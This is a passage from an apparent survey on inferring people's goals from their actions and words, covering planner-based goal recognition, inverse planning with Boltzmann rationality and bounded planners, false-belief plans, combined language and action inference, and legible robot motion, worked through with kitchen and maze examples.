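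This exception never came up in the random scenarios that Masters and Sardina generated from game maps and room layouts, and the simpler formula was at least four times as fast in the room layouts. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, between the best plan for a goal and the best plan that contains the observations. But the exception is common in a kitchen. Every plan for tea opens the left cupboard, so the simpler formula gives tea a likelihood of 0.5 instead of 1, and tea's posterior drops from 0.71 to 0.55. Masters and Sardina's results therefore support using the simpler formula for walking, but not for household tasks.

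Masters and Sardina also showed that the observer can rank the goals without knowing the route so far. Suppose gate 1 is 100 metres from an airport's entrance and gate 2 is 150 metres from it. A passenger who came in through the entrance is now 60 metres from gate 1 and 90 from gate 2. The passenger has got 40 metres closer to gate 1 and 60 metres closer to gate 2, so gate 2 is more likely. The distance already walked is the same whichever gate they want, so it cancels out. The airport could work out in advance the most likely gate for every point on the floor, and start tracking people only when they reach a point that matters.

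The cancellation works because an observer can determine how far a walker has got from the walker's location alone. The equivalent for a cook is the state of the whole kitchen, including what is in the pan. An observer that sees only a few of the cook's actions doesn't know that state, and the most efficient way to fill in the actions it missed may differ from one goal to the next.

### Updating after each action

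An assistant has to revise its inference every time the person acts, and rerunning the 2010 method each time repeats a lot of work. *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring* (2016), by Vered, Kaminka and Biham, describes a program that avoids most of this repetition. The program first plans an ideal route from the start to each goal and stores the results. After each observation, it plans only from the actor's current position to each goal. With 20 goals and 10 observations, Meneguzzi and Pereira's formulas give 400 planner runs for the 2010 method and at most 220 for this kind of updating.

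Vered and colleagues score each goal by a ratio:

score(G) = cost of the ideal plan / (cost so far + cost of the rest)

A 5-metre detour lowers the score to 0.67 (10/15) on a 10-metre trip, but only to 0.95 (100/105) on a 100-metre trip. A method that uses the difference in length instead of the ratio treats the two detours alike. Scoring by the ratio worked better than scoring by the difference for recognizing goals on 12 navigation problems.

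The researchers also compared the program with 19 people, who watched an object move through a three-dimensional space and ranked six possible destinations after each move. People settled on some destinations sooner than the program did. They tended to ignore two others, one in mid-air and one on a different floor, although all six stayed on display. When the object took a detour past other destinations, people's rankings generally got worse by more than the program's did. In a second test, 20 people saw the edges of someone's drawing of a polygon one at a time and guessed which polygon it was. They often recognized triangles from a single edge, when every shape was still possible.

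Vered and colleagues conclude that people use knowledge from outside the problem. This made the human observers faster but led them to rule out some correct answers too early. Planner-based recognizers mostly don't use such knowledge. Meneguzzi and Pereira report that virtually all of them treat every goal as equally likely instead of using real priors, which Bayes' rule allows for.

### People who have to search

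All of these methods assume that the actor knows where everything is. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) drops this assumption. In its example, a man is searching three drawers for item A, item B or both, with priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. He believes that A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4, and that B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. He also has a 20% chance of overlooking an item in front of him.

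The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The return to drawer 1 makes sense here because he probably missed A the first time, but it would serve no purpose under a method that assumed full knowledge. The posteriors are 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both.

The program uses a POMDP planner to estimate the cost of reaching each goal from each belief state. It then simulates the actor many times for each goal, choosing lower-cost actions more often. The fraction of simulations that contain the observed actions is the goal's likelihood. This fraction takes all the simulated plans into account, so it avoids the approximation in the 2010 formula. With 10,000 simulations per goal, the program identified the true goal in 77% of the drawer problems when it saw 30% of the actions, and in 93% when it saw 70%. Processing one sequence took about 39 seconds.

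The observer still has to know what the actor believes, or at least have a list of possible beliefs with a probability for each. Ramírez and Geffner left for future work the case where the actor and the observer have different models.

### What can go wrong

A planner-based observer no longer needs a list of plans, but it needs an accurate model of the actions and their costs. If the model omits the microwave, the observer will treat a walk to the microwave as a detour. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 tests gave every action a cost of 1. In a real kitchen, that would make opening a drawer as costly as peeling the potatoes, and a person who avoids peeling will look inefficient to the observer.

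The observer still needs a list of goals that includes the true one. Adding a goal is much easier than adding all the plans for it, so the list can be longer than the one in a plan library. But most of these methods run the planner for every goal, so a longer list slows recognition.

People often pursue several goals at once, but the usual formulation assumes one true goal. Ramírez and Geffner address this by listing combinations of goals as additional candidates. A planner can find a joint plan in which one pot of hot water serves both the tea and the pasta, whereas a plan library has no general way to merge two stored plans. However, the number of candidates grows quickly, and the 2010 method runs the planner twice for each. Ten single goals become 55 candidates when pairs are included and 175 when triples are added.

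Steps that a person has not taken are harder to use with a planner than in PHATT, a library-based program that tracks pending steps. The 2009 paper suggests removing an action from the model if an observer would certainly have noticed it and didn't. That works for a record of a finished activity, but while the person is still busy, it would rule out steps they have not got to yet.

The published accuracy figures probably overstate how well these methods work, because in most of the tests a planner also generated the actor's behavior. Meneguzzi and Pereira point out that most test problems come from planning competitions and are not necessarily realistic. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses part of the problem by building test sets from multiple plans, which makes the simulated actors more varied but still doesn't test the methods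 on people.

People depart from the optimal plan systematically, for example by failing to think far enough ahead, and the cost-based formulas count every departure as evidence against the true goal. Lowering β reduces this penalty, but it does so for all goals at once. In the kitchen example, with β at 0.1, opening the left cupboard raises the probability of tea only from 0.4 to 0.58, even though tea is the only goal on the list that requires opening it.

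## Inferring the goals of people who plan imperfectly

Inverse planning infers a person's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would lead a planner to act as the person did. It closely resembles planner-based recognition, and *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) notes that researchers developed the two ideas independently at about the same time. They differ mainly in purpose. Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning to explain how people understand each other, so they paid more attention to what the person believes, how far ahead the person looks and how often the person makes mistakes. An assistant needs these details too, because the people who most need help are often those whose plans are going wrong.

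### What one open cupboard reveals

Inverse planning usually applies Boltzmann rationality to one action at a time. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a typical version of the rule:

P(action | belief, goal) is proportional to e^(−β × cost of the best plan that starts with the action)

The cost depends on where the person believes things are, which may not be where they really are.

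In the kitchen with two cupboards, suppose the cheapest way to make tea costs 4 if the person opens the left cupboard first, and 6 if they open the right one first and have to start again. For coffee and pasta, the costs are reversed. With β at 1:

P(left | tea) = e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) ≈ 0.88

P(left | coffee) = P(left | pasta) = e^(−6) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) ≈ 0.12

The person opens the left cupboard. Multiplying by the priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.352, 0.048 and 0.024, and dividing by their sum gives posteriors of 0.83 for tea, 0.11 for coffee and 0.06 for pasta. (The cost-difference formula compares plans that open the left cupboard with plans that never do. This rule compares the two cupboards as first choices.)

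With β at 0.5, the posteriors are 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. The person did the same thing, but the observer now assumes they are less reliable. An assistant that starts making tea at 80% confidence would act in the first case and wait in the second.

### Guessing where an alien is going

*Action understanding as inverse planning* tested whether people's guesses about each other follow a model of this kind. Sixteen participants watched animations of an "alien", shown as a small circle, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

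The researchers compared the ratings with predictions from three inverse planning models and from a rule of thumb based only on the alien's last move. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Judging as the alien moves | Judging afterwards |
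|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Possible subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb does almost as well as the best model because most paths point to the same goal throughout. It fails in some mazes where the wall has a gap. In one, the alien walks around the wall instead of through the gap, then makes a move that fits goals A and B equally well. People rate A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb doesn't use the earlier moves, so it gives the two goals about the same probability. If the next move points clearly to B, people switch to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gives A a higher probability.

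The fixed-goal model fits the first experiment best at β = 0.5, while the changing-goal model fits it best at β = 2. The fixed-goal model cannot represent a change of mind, so it can only fit one as carelessness, which requires a low β. A low best-fitting β may therefore reflect something missing from the model rather than erratic behavior by the person.

### Lunch from a truck that isn't there

The maze models assume that the actor knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. Campus has only two truck parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near one, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building,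 sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The truck never appears in the scene, so an observer can't infer this desire by asking which visible object he is approaching.

The model treats the student as a POMDP planner and infers his beliefs and desires together. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes:

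P(his mental states, situation | action) is proportional to P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | what he sees, old belief) × P(what he sees | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first factor is Boltzmann rationality, the second covers how he revises his belief after seeing the far spot, the third covers his line of sight, and the last is the prior.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows the trucks' locations correlated at only 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. So a system meant to infer only the goal still does better if it also models beliefs. A version in which walking takes no effort did about as badly, at 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs.

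In a second experiment, participants knew the student's preferences but could not see which food cart was where. They worked out the carts' positions from his route, and the model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91. A household assistant could similarly infer that when someone looks into a cupboard and turns away, what they wanted probably isn't there.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) extends this line of work to building with blocks. Its 60 participants saw an agent act on an initial arrangement and chose which of two finished structures the agent was building. They also inferred actions in separate trials. Predictions from the paper's model, GenEA, correlated with their judgments at 0.88.

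These correlations measure how well a model predicts observers' guesses, not whether the guesses are right. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no real goal to check the guesses against. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational agent. Their results are good evidence that people expect each other to be roughly rational, but weaker evidence that people actually behave that way.

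### Pauses and impossible goals

Zhang and colleagues studied two clues to a person's goal other than actions: thinking time and whether the goal is achievable. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. They recruited 100 people and excluded five. Participants first tried 23 puzzles, nine of which were impossible. They then saw puzzles with two possible targets and judged which target another player was aiming for.

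Before the player had moved, participants leaned towards the easier target. When only one target was reachable, 61% of answers favoured it. A simple formula captured these expectations. It gives each target a difficulty of 5 plus the length of the shortest solution, which it caps at 26, and treats impossible targets as being at the cap. The prior is then:

P(A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B)

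If goal A takes 5 steps and goal B takes 15, their difficulties are 10 and 20, so A's prior is two thirds. The formula's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91. The formula would be a simple way to improve on equal priors if people pursue easy goals more often, but the study did not test whether they do.

One informative move outweighed these expectations. In puzzles where the first free move pointed to one target, participants' average confidence in the reachable target started at 0.56. It rose to 0.81 after a move towards that target and fell to 0.24 after a move towards the impossible one. People readily infer that someone is attempting the impossible, whereas classical planners discard unreachable goals from the start. In the first phase, participants took about 15 steps on average to recognize that a puzzle was impossible. A helper could save someone those steps, but only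 if it considers impossible goals. For example, if it rules out coffee as a guest's goal because none is left, it won't know to tell the guest that the coffee has run out.

Thinking time had less effect on observers' judgments. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, they paused at the key step for an average of 2.8 seconds if the target was easy and 7.8 seconds if it was hard, so the length of a pause is evidence of which target a player has. As observers, they made some use of this evidence: a short pause raised their confidence in the easy target from 0.69 to 0.86, while a long one raised it only to 0.75. In puzzles where a pause could mean that the player was choosing between two routes, its length made almost no difference. Over the whole data set, a model that ignored timing fitted slightly better than one that used it.

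The choice of planner affected the fit most. The best-fitting model simulated players who plan as they go. Ramírez and Geffner's method, which works out complete plans in advance, fitted much worse.

### People who plan a few steps at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a recognizer around piecemeal planning. One of their test settings is a maze with locked doors, three gems, and single-use keys. In one example, a walker who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way without collecting the other keys needed, which puts the gem out of reach. A method that assumes the goal is still achievable will then rule out the blue gem, although a person watching can see that the walker wanted it and planned badly.

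Most Boltzmann models assume that people plan perfectly and then slip when they act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the imperfection in the planning instead. Their simulated person draws a random search budget, which limits how many states they can consider before acting. With the settings in the main tests, the average budget is about 38 states. The person then searches from the current state, usually exploring promising states first:

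P(explore state s next) is proportional to e^(−f(s)/γ)

Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the person has a partial plan leading to a promising state. They follow it and plan again only when it ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer inverts this model with a particle filter, a method that tracks a limited number of weighted guesses instead of every possibility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their version Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It works as follows:

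1. Draw a set of guesses, or particles, from the prior over goals. Each particle has a goal and, at first, an empty plan. The main tests used 10 particles per goal.
2. At each time step, move every particle forward by one action. Run the planner only for particles whose plans have run out or no longer apply.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that particle were correct.
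4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that poor guesses tend to disappear and good ones multiply.
5. After redrawing, give some particles a different goal close to the person's current state, or replan from around the time when the particle's path and the real one diverged. This step can bring back a goal that the filter dropped too early.

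The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. If the particles for the blue gem have 60% of the weight, the probability that the person's goal is the blue gem is 0.6. The method is fast because the observer, like the person, plans only a little at a time.

Halfway through the actor's path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of the maze problems and 84% of the Block Words block-stacking problems. A Boltzmann baseline that tries to compute the best action in every state for every goal scored 33% and 49%. It also took 154 seconds per step in the maze, while SIPS took less than one second. But the baseline failed mainly because its calculations did not finish. When the researchers gave it the actor's path in advance so it could focus on the relevant states, it scored 60% and 80%. Much of SIPS's advantage in these tests therefore comes from needing less computation.

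A pilot study provides better evidence for the psychological assumption. Eight people judged ten paths through the maze, and their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the baseline, even though the baseline had advance information. In one path, the walker picks up a key, appears to head for the yellow gem, and then turns back for a second key. People and SIPS both switch to the blue gem at that point, but the baseline still favours the yellow one, because it models mistakes as random slips in action and so treats undoing a step as fairly ordinary.

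The simulated actors in the accuracy tests planned the way SIPS assumes, so the researchers also tested it on paths from five people. The assumption carried over well to the maze problems and less well to the Block Words problems. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze problems, compared with 73% for the matching simulated actors. In Block Words, it did so in 73% of the problems, compared with 87% for the simulated actors.

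SIPS chooses from a fixed list of goals. For robots that learn from demonstrations, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this restriction by writing each possible goal as a short Python program, so the observer can compose goals nobody listed. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead focuses on an assistant that keeps a probability distribution over a person's lasting cognitive limits and current state of mind, and updates it while helping.

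### Good plans built on false beliefs

A guest who mistakenly believes that the coffee is in the left cupboard may still plan perfectly well. Given this belief, the lowest-cost plan for coffee starts with opening that cupboard and has a cost of 4. If the observer knows about the belief, opening the left cupboard is equally good evidence for tea and coffee, and with β at 1 the posteriors are 0.48 for each and 0.03 for pasta. If the observer thinks the guest is 50% likely to hold the belief, the posteriors are 0.61 for tea and 0.35 for coffee. An observer that never considers the possibility keeps the posterior for tea at 0.83 and may serve the wrong drink.

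*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for such cases. "Epistemic" means that the model includes what each person believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice is taking a cake to a party but has the wrong address. Her plan is "ill-formed", a term from Pollack's research on people whose questions rest on mistaken plans. An ill-formed plan would work if the actor's beliefs were true, but the observer believes it will fail. If Alice buys the cake and then throws it away, her plan is "incoherent", meaning that it would fail even if her beliefs were true.

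An assistant can use this distinction to decide how to respond. If Alice's plan is ill-formed, the assistant can correct her by giving her the right address. If her plan looks incoherent, the assistant has probably misunderstood what she believes or wants, and should ask her or gather more evidence.

Shvo and colleagues infer the goal by adapting Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison. Their planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not, where each plan must end with the actor believing that the goal is met. The method also covers goals about beliefs. If Alice hides the cake in a dark bag, the observer can infer that she wants to bring it without Eve finding out.

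One of their tests shows how much a wrong assumption about a person's beliefs can matter. Eve needs help and sets off towards Alice, not knowing that Alice has moved. Bob watches Eve and has to work out where she is going. The researchers simulated 20 versions of this scene. After 10% of Eve's actions, Bob ranked her true destination first in 90% of cases if he knew about her mistake, and in 10% if he assumed she knew where Alice really was. After 30% of her actions, the figures were 100% and 15%. With the wrong assumption, Bob might well conclude that Eve was coming to see him. However, when Bob knew about the mistake, it was because the researchers had told him what Eve believed. A real assistant would have to infer her beliefs, and the test doesn't show how well it could do that.

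### Whether behaviour can separate wants from mistakes

Every method in this section relies on assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, even if it already knows what a person would do in every situation.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Suppose someone makes tea every morning. They may like tea and choose what they like, hate tea and always choose what they like least, or want nothing and make tea anyway. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching more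 mornings won't show which one is right.

The kitchen calculation assumes one of the first two descriptions by setting β to 1. If β were −1, people would tend to choose less efficient plans, and opening the left cupboard would give probabilities of 0.61 for coffee, 0.31 for pasta and 0.08 for tea. The sign of β can't be determined from the open cupboard alone.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that:

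(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer, since it only has to flip two signs. So we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

They also argue that the empty description, in which the person wants nothing, is simpler than a realistic one. It needs little beyond a record of the behaviour, while a realistic description has to specify every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic descriptions are complex, and their measure of complexity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

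People nevertheless constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. An observer that starts with some of these may be able to infer the rest from data. One such assumption, which hardly anyone would dispute, is that β is positive. The maze and food-truck experiments suggest others, such as that people avoid needless walking and usually stick to their goals. Given these assumptions, inferring whether someone wants tea or coffee is an ordinary statistical problem.

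Goals are harder to infer when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone opens the biscuit tin every evening, and the assistant is considering two goals, eating biscuits and cutting down. If opening the tin has a probability of 0.88 under the first goal and 0.12 under the second, each evening multiplies the odds in favour of the first by more than 7, and five evenings multiply them by more than 20,000. This calculation treats each evening as an independent slip, whereas a habit produces the same slip every time. The assistant would become almost certain that the person wants biscuits, even though the person might say they have been trying to stop for years.

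Better experiments can help with part of the problem. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about how to choose settings in which behaviour reveals the most about a person's cognitive limits. But the researcher first has to assume which limits people could have.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more radical objection that assistance games, in which a helper is uncertain about a person's objective and tries to learn it, still assume there is a single objective to learn. If some human values can't be compared with each other, no such objective exists, and the helper's uncertainty about what the objective is doesn't allow for that possibility. The objection is stronger against a machine meant to learn all of someone's values than against one trying to work out what they are cooking.

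### What a wrong model of the person costs

*AssistanceZero* (2025) measured how the choice of human model affects an assistant's help. The researchers trained assistants to help build block structures, using eight models of the human builder, and then paired each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational builders did worst. The best were trained with models that combine imitation of real players with planning. These assistants increased the share of the structure that got built and reduced the number of actions the builder had to take. All the builders in this comparison were simulated, so it shows only that assistants trained with idealized builders cope badly with other simulated builders, and real people could be harder still to help.

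A model learned from data can perform worse than a simple rule. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, simulated actors who pursue the same goals in four different styles, and an observer that infers both the goal and the style. The observer predicted the actor's moves first with a simple rule based on distance, then with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text, trained on recorded paths. The score is higher when the observer settles on the true goal early and stays with it. Replacing the rule with the model reduced the score in all nine combinations of grid size and starting distance, by 1 to 10 percentage points. On the smallest grid, with the actor starting close by, the score fell from 38% to 28%.

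The network's uncertain predictions were making the observer's beliefs less accurate. When the researchers used the network's predictions only if it was confident, and the simple rule otherwise, the scores came within 3 points of the original in all nine settings and were sometimes higher.

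## When people speak or act so as to be understood

When a person is trying to be understood, the helper can also draw conclusions from their choice of words or movements. If a guest asks for "the mug on the left", the helper can assume that there is another mug and that the guest doesn't want it.

Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Grice to show the difference between communicating and merely causing someone to act. A man throws a coin out of the window, expecting a greedy visitor to run out after it. The visitor leaves, as the man wanted, but the man hasn't told him to leave. To do that, the man would have to get the visitor to recognize what he intended.

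### The clerk who adds the gate

In the late 1970s, James Allen and Raymond Perrault built a program that played the clerk at a railway information desk. Their best-known account of it is *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980). When a traveller asks what time a train leaves, the program gives both the time and the gate, though the traveller asked only for the time.

The clerk first infers the plan behind the question. Someone who asks for a departure time probably plans to board the train, so they must be at the right gate at the right time. The clerk then looks for obstacles, which are goals in the plan that the traveller can't easily achieve without help. The question shows that the traveller doesn't know the time, but the clerk has to examine the plan to see that they also need to know the gate, so the reply gives both.

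Inferring the plan can take several steps, because people often ask for things indirectly. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, trace what the clerk infers from the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?":

1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who ask whether something is true often want it to be true, so the traveller probably wants the clerk to know the time.
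3. The clerk has to know the time in order to tell anyone, so the traveller probably wants to be told.
4. Telling someone the time results in their knowing it, so the traveller wants to know the time.

The clerk replies, "Yes, at 3:15."

None of these steps is certain. The second can go wrong, for example, because someone who asks whether a train is late may well hope it isn't. The program therefore rates competing interpretations by rules of thumb. One rule lowers the rating of any plan in which a person acts to bring about a result they believe they already have. If the traveller obviously knows the clerk has a timetable, the literal question would be pointless, so the indirect request becomes more plausible.

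Another rule lowers the rating of plans that include an impossible action. This can cause a system to miss the plan of a traveller who asks for the gate of a cancelled train and needs to hear that it isn't running. Martha Pollack, who called plans built on false beliefs "ill-formed", later argued that a cooperative system must be able to infer them too.

Allen and Perrault also distinguish the inferences that a speaker intended from those that the hearer makes only to be helpful. A parent leaving a child at the station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes. A stranger who asks the clerk the same question usually intends the clerk to infer a request for the departure time. The difference matters when the clerk can't give the time. "Yes" or "no" fully answers the literal question, but if the question was a request, the clerk should explain why they can't fulfil it.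 Allen and Perrault represent this distinction by giving each inference rule a second version that applies only when the hearer believes that the speaker wanted the inference made.

A shop assistant who answers "Where are the steaks?" with "How many do you want?" has inferred that the customer wants steaks and is offering to get them. The customer may have intended to fetch them without help. An assistant that anticipates needs will often do the same, acting on an inference that the person never meant it to make.

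The same few rules explain why "I want the salt" can be a request and "Do I want the salt?" can't. Speakers learn nothing by asking someone else what they themselves want, so the question can't be part of a plan to get the salt. But the program's ratings are not probabilities, so there is no principled way to weigh a question against other evidence, such as the traveller already running towards a platform.

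### Combining words and actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, use Bayes' rule to combine evidence from a person's words and actions. Their system, CLIPS, extends inverse planning to people who talk to their assistant.

CLIPS assumes that the person works out a joint plan covering both their own actions and the assistant's. The person follows their part of it with Boltzmann rationality. At any step they may also speak, in which case they look a few steps ahead in the plan, pick a small number of its important actions and put them into words. The assistant reasons backwards from what it sees and hears:

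P(goal, plan | words, actions) is proportional to P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(person's actions | plan)

A language model helps with the middle factor. CLIPS lists the commands that the person could have drawn from the plan, such as "hand over key 1, where key 1 is blue". The language model, after seeing a few examples of commands paired with English sentences, gives the probability that a person would express each command in the words the assistant heard. CLIPS then adds up the possibilities:

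P(words | plan) = sum over commands of P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

The planner, rather than the language model, infers the goal and chooses an action, so the researchers could use small models. They preferred base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, because their probabilities are more spread out.

The kitchen with two cupboards shows how the evidence combines. The priors are 0.4 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 0.2 for pasta. The person opens the right cupboard, which holds the coffee and pasta, and says, "Can you pass me the pot?" The kitchen has a teapot, a coffee pot and a cooking pot. Suppose the request has probability 0.3 if the person is making tea or coffee, and 0.1 if they are making pasta, since many cooks would say "pan". As before, opening the right cupboard has probability 0.12 for tea and 0.88 for each of the other two.

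| Evidence | Tea | Coffee | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Action only | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The words alone could mean tea or coffee, and the action alone could well mean pasta. Together they make the coffee pot a good choice.

CLIPS leaves the assistant's own actions out of the calculation, for the same reason as Goldman and colleagues' plan-library model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that if an assistant has stood still so far and treats its inaction as part of the person's plan, it will infer that the person has a goal that requires no help.

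For each possible action, CLIPS estimates how much effort the rest of the task would take under each goal. It then takes the action with the lowest average effort, weighting each goal by its probability. It can therefore help while several goals are still plausible. In one test problem, a player asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one.

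### How well CLIPS helps

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game of doors, keys and gems, and on 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the goals include setting tables and preparing ingredients. The game has four possible goals, and the person gives one instruction. For comparison, they ran versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the actions, and a "literal listener" that searched for something matching the instruction without taking the person's goal into account. They also compared it with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images.

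The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal and the length of the resulting plan relative to the plan with CLIPS.

| Method | Game: true goal | Game: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
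| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |

The actions alone revealed little in the game, where a blind guess among the four gems would score 0.25. One sentence revealed much more, and the sentence and actions together revealed more than either alone.

A hundred people also each judged 15 problems from the game. On average, they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, slightly lower than CLIPS did, and their average judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with CLIPS's inferences. When asked how the assistant should help, they chose 85% of the correct options, while CLIPS chose 97%.

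Some of the test problems resemble the clerk's. A player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS brings both. In a household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A good helper will bring three of each. The literal listener cannot infer the number, because only the person's actions show it.

CLIPS had a large advantage in these tests. The researchers wrote the problems themselves, though they based them on communication they had seen in earlier exploratory studies. The helpfulness tests used a simulated person who followed a joint plan to the true goal, just as CLIPS assumes people do. Real people may give an instruction and then change their minds, or ask for the wrong key. The comparison with GPT-4V was also uneven, because GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation that the human judges watched.

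CLIPS checks every combination of goal, plan and command, which works when the possible goals are four gems but not when they include everything a person might want at home. It also can't ask clarifying questions, such as which pot the person means.

### Movements that reveal the goal early

People can inform an observer through movement as well as speech. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, studied this with the robot as the actor and the person as the observer. A predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and is usually the most efficient. A legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

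Their score for legibility is an average of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal during the motion, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = sum over times t of (T − t) × P(true goal | motion up to t) / sum over times t of (T − t)

Here T is the time at which the motion ends. Like the planner-based recognizers, the observer in this formula expects efficient movement.

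Suppose two cups stand 12 units in front of a robot's hand, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup. If it reaches straight for the cup, an observer with equal priors and β = 1 gives that cup a probability of 0.62 when the hand is a quarter of the way forward, 0.79 halfway and 0.95 at three quarters. Averaging these probabilities with weights of 3, 2 and 1 gives a legibility of 0.73. If the hand instead swings out to the right at once and then moves straight ahead, the path is only 7% longer, but the probabilities rise to 0.86, 0.92 and 0.98 and the legibility to 0.90.

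Exaggeration is also a principle of Disney animation. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* points out that the exaggeration in the robot's motion emerges from the mathematics without anyone adding it.

Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the motion could stray from what people expect, and tested the results on people new to the robot. People found the motion significantly more legible within the limit, but beyond it they became confused and much less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. The formula doesn't predict this because it assumes that the true goal is one of the candidates, whereas a person watching a very odd reach can also suspect that the robot has some other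 goal or is broken.

Dragan later tested legible motion in a shared physical task, where people had to act on their guess about the robot's goal. The results suggest that legible motion improved task performance, made the collaboration more fluent and increased trust (Dragan, 2015, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*).

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* applies the idea to plans made of separate actions. The program generates a range of plans for the goal, scores each by how well an observer could infer the goal after every step, and keeps the most legible. More legible plans were generally less efficient, but how much legibility a plan could gain varied by domain. Sometimes a plan should become more legible without losing any efficiency. For example, a person who has to fetch both the tea and the kettle can take the tea first, since a watching helper can infer much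 more from that than from seeing them take the kettle.

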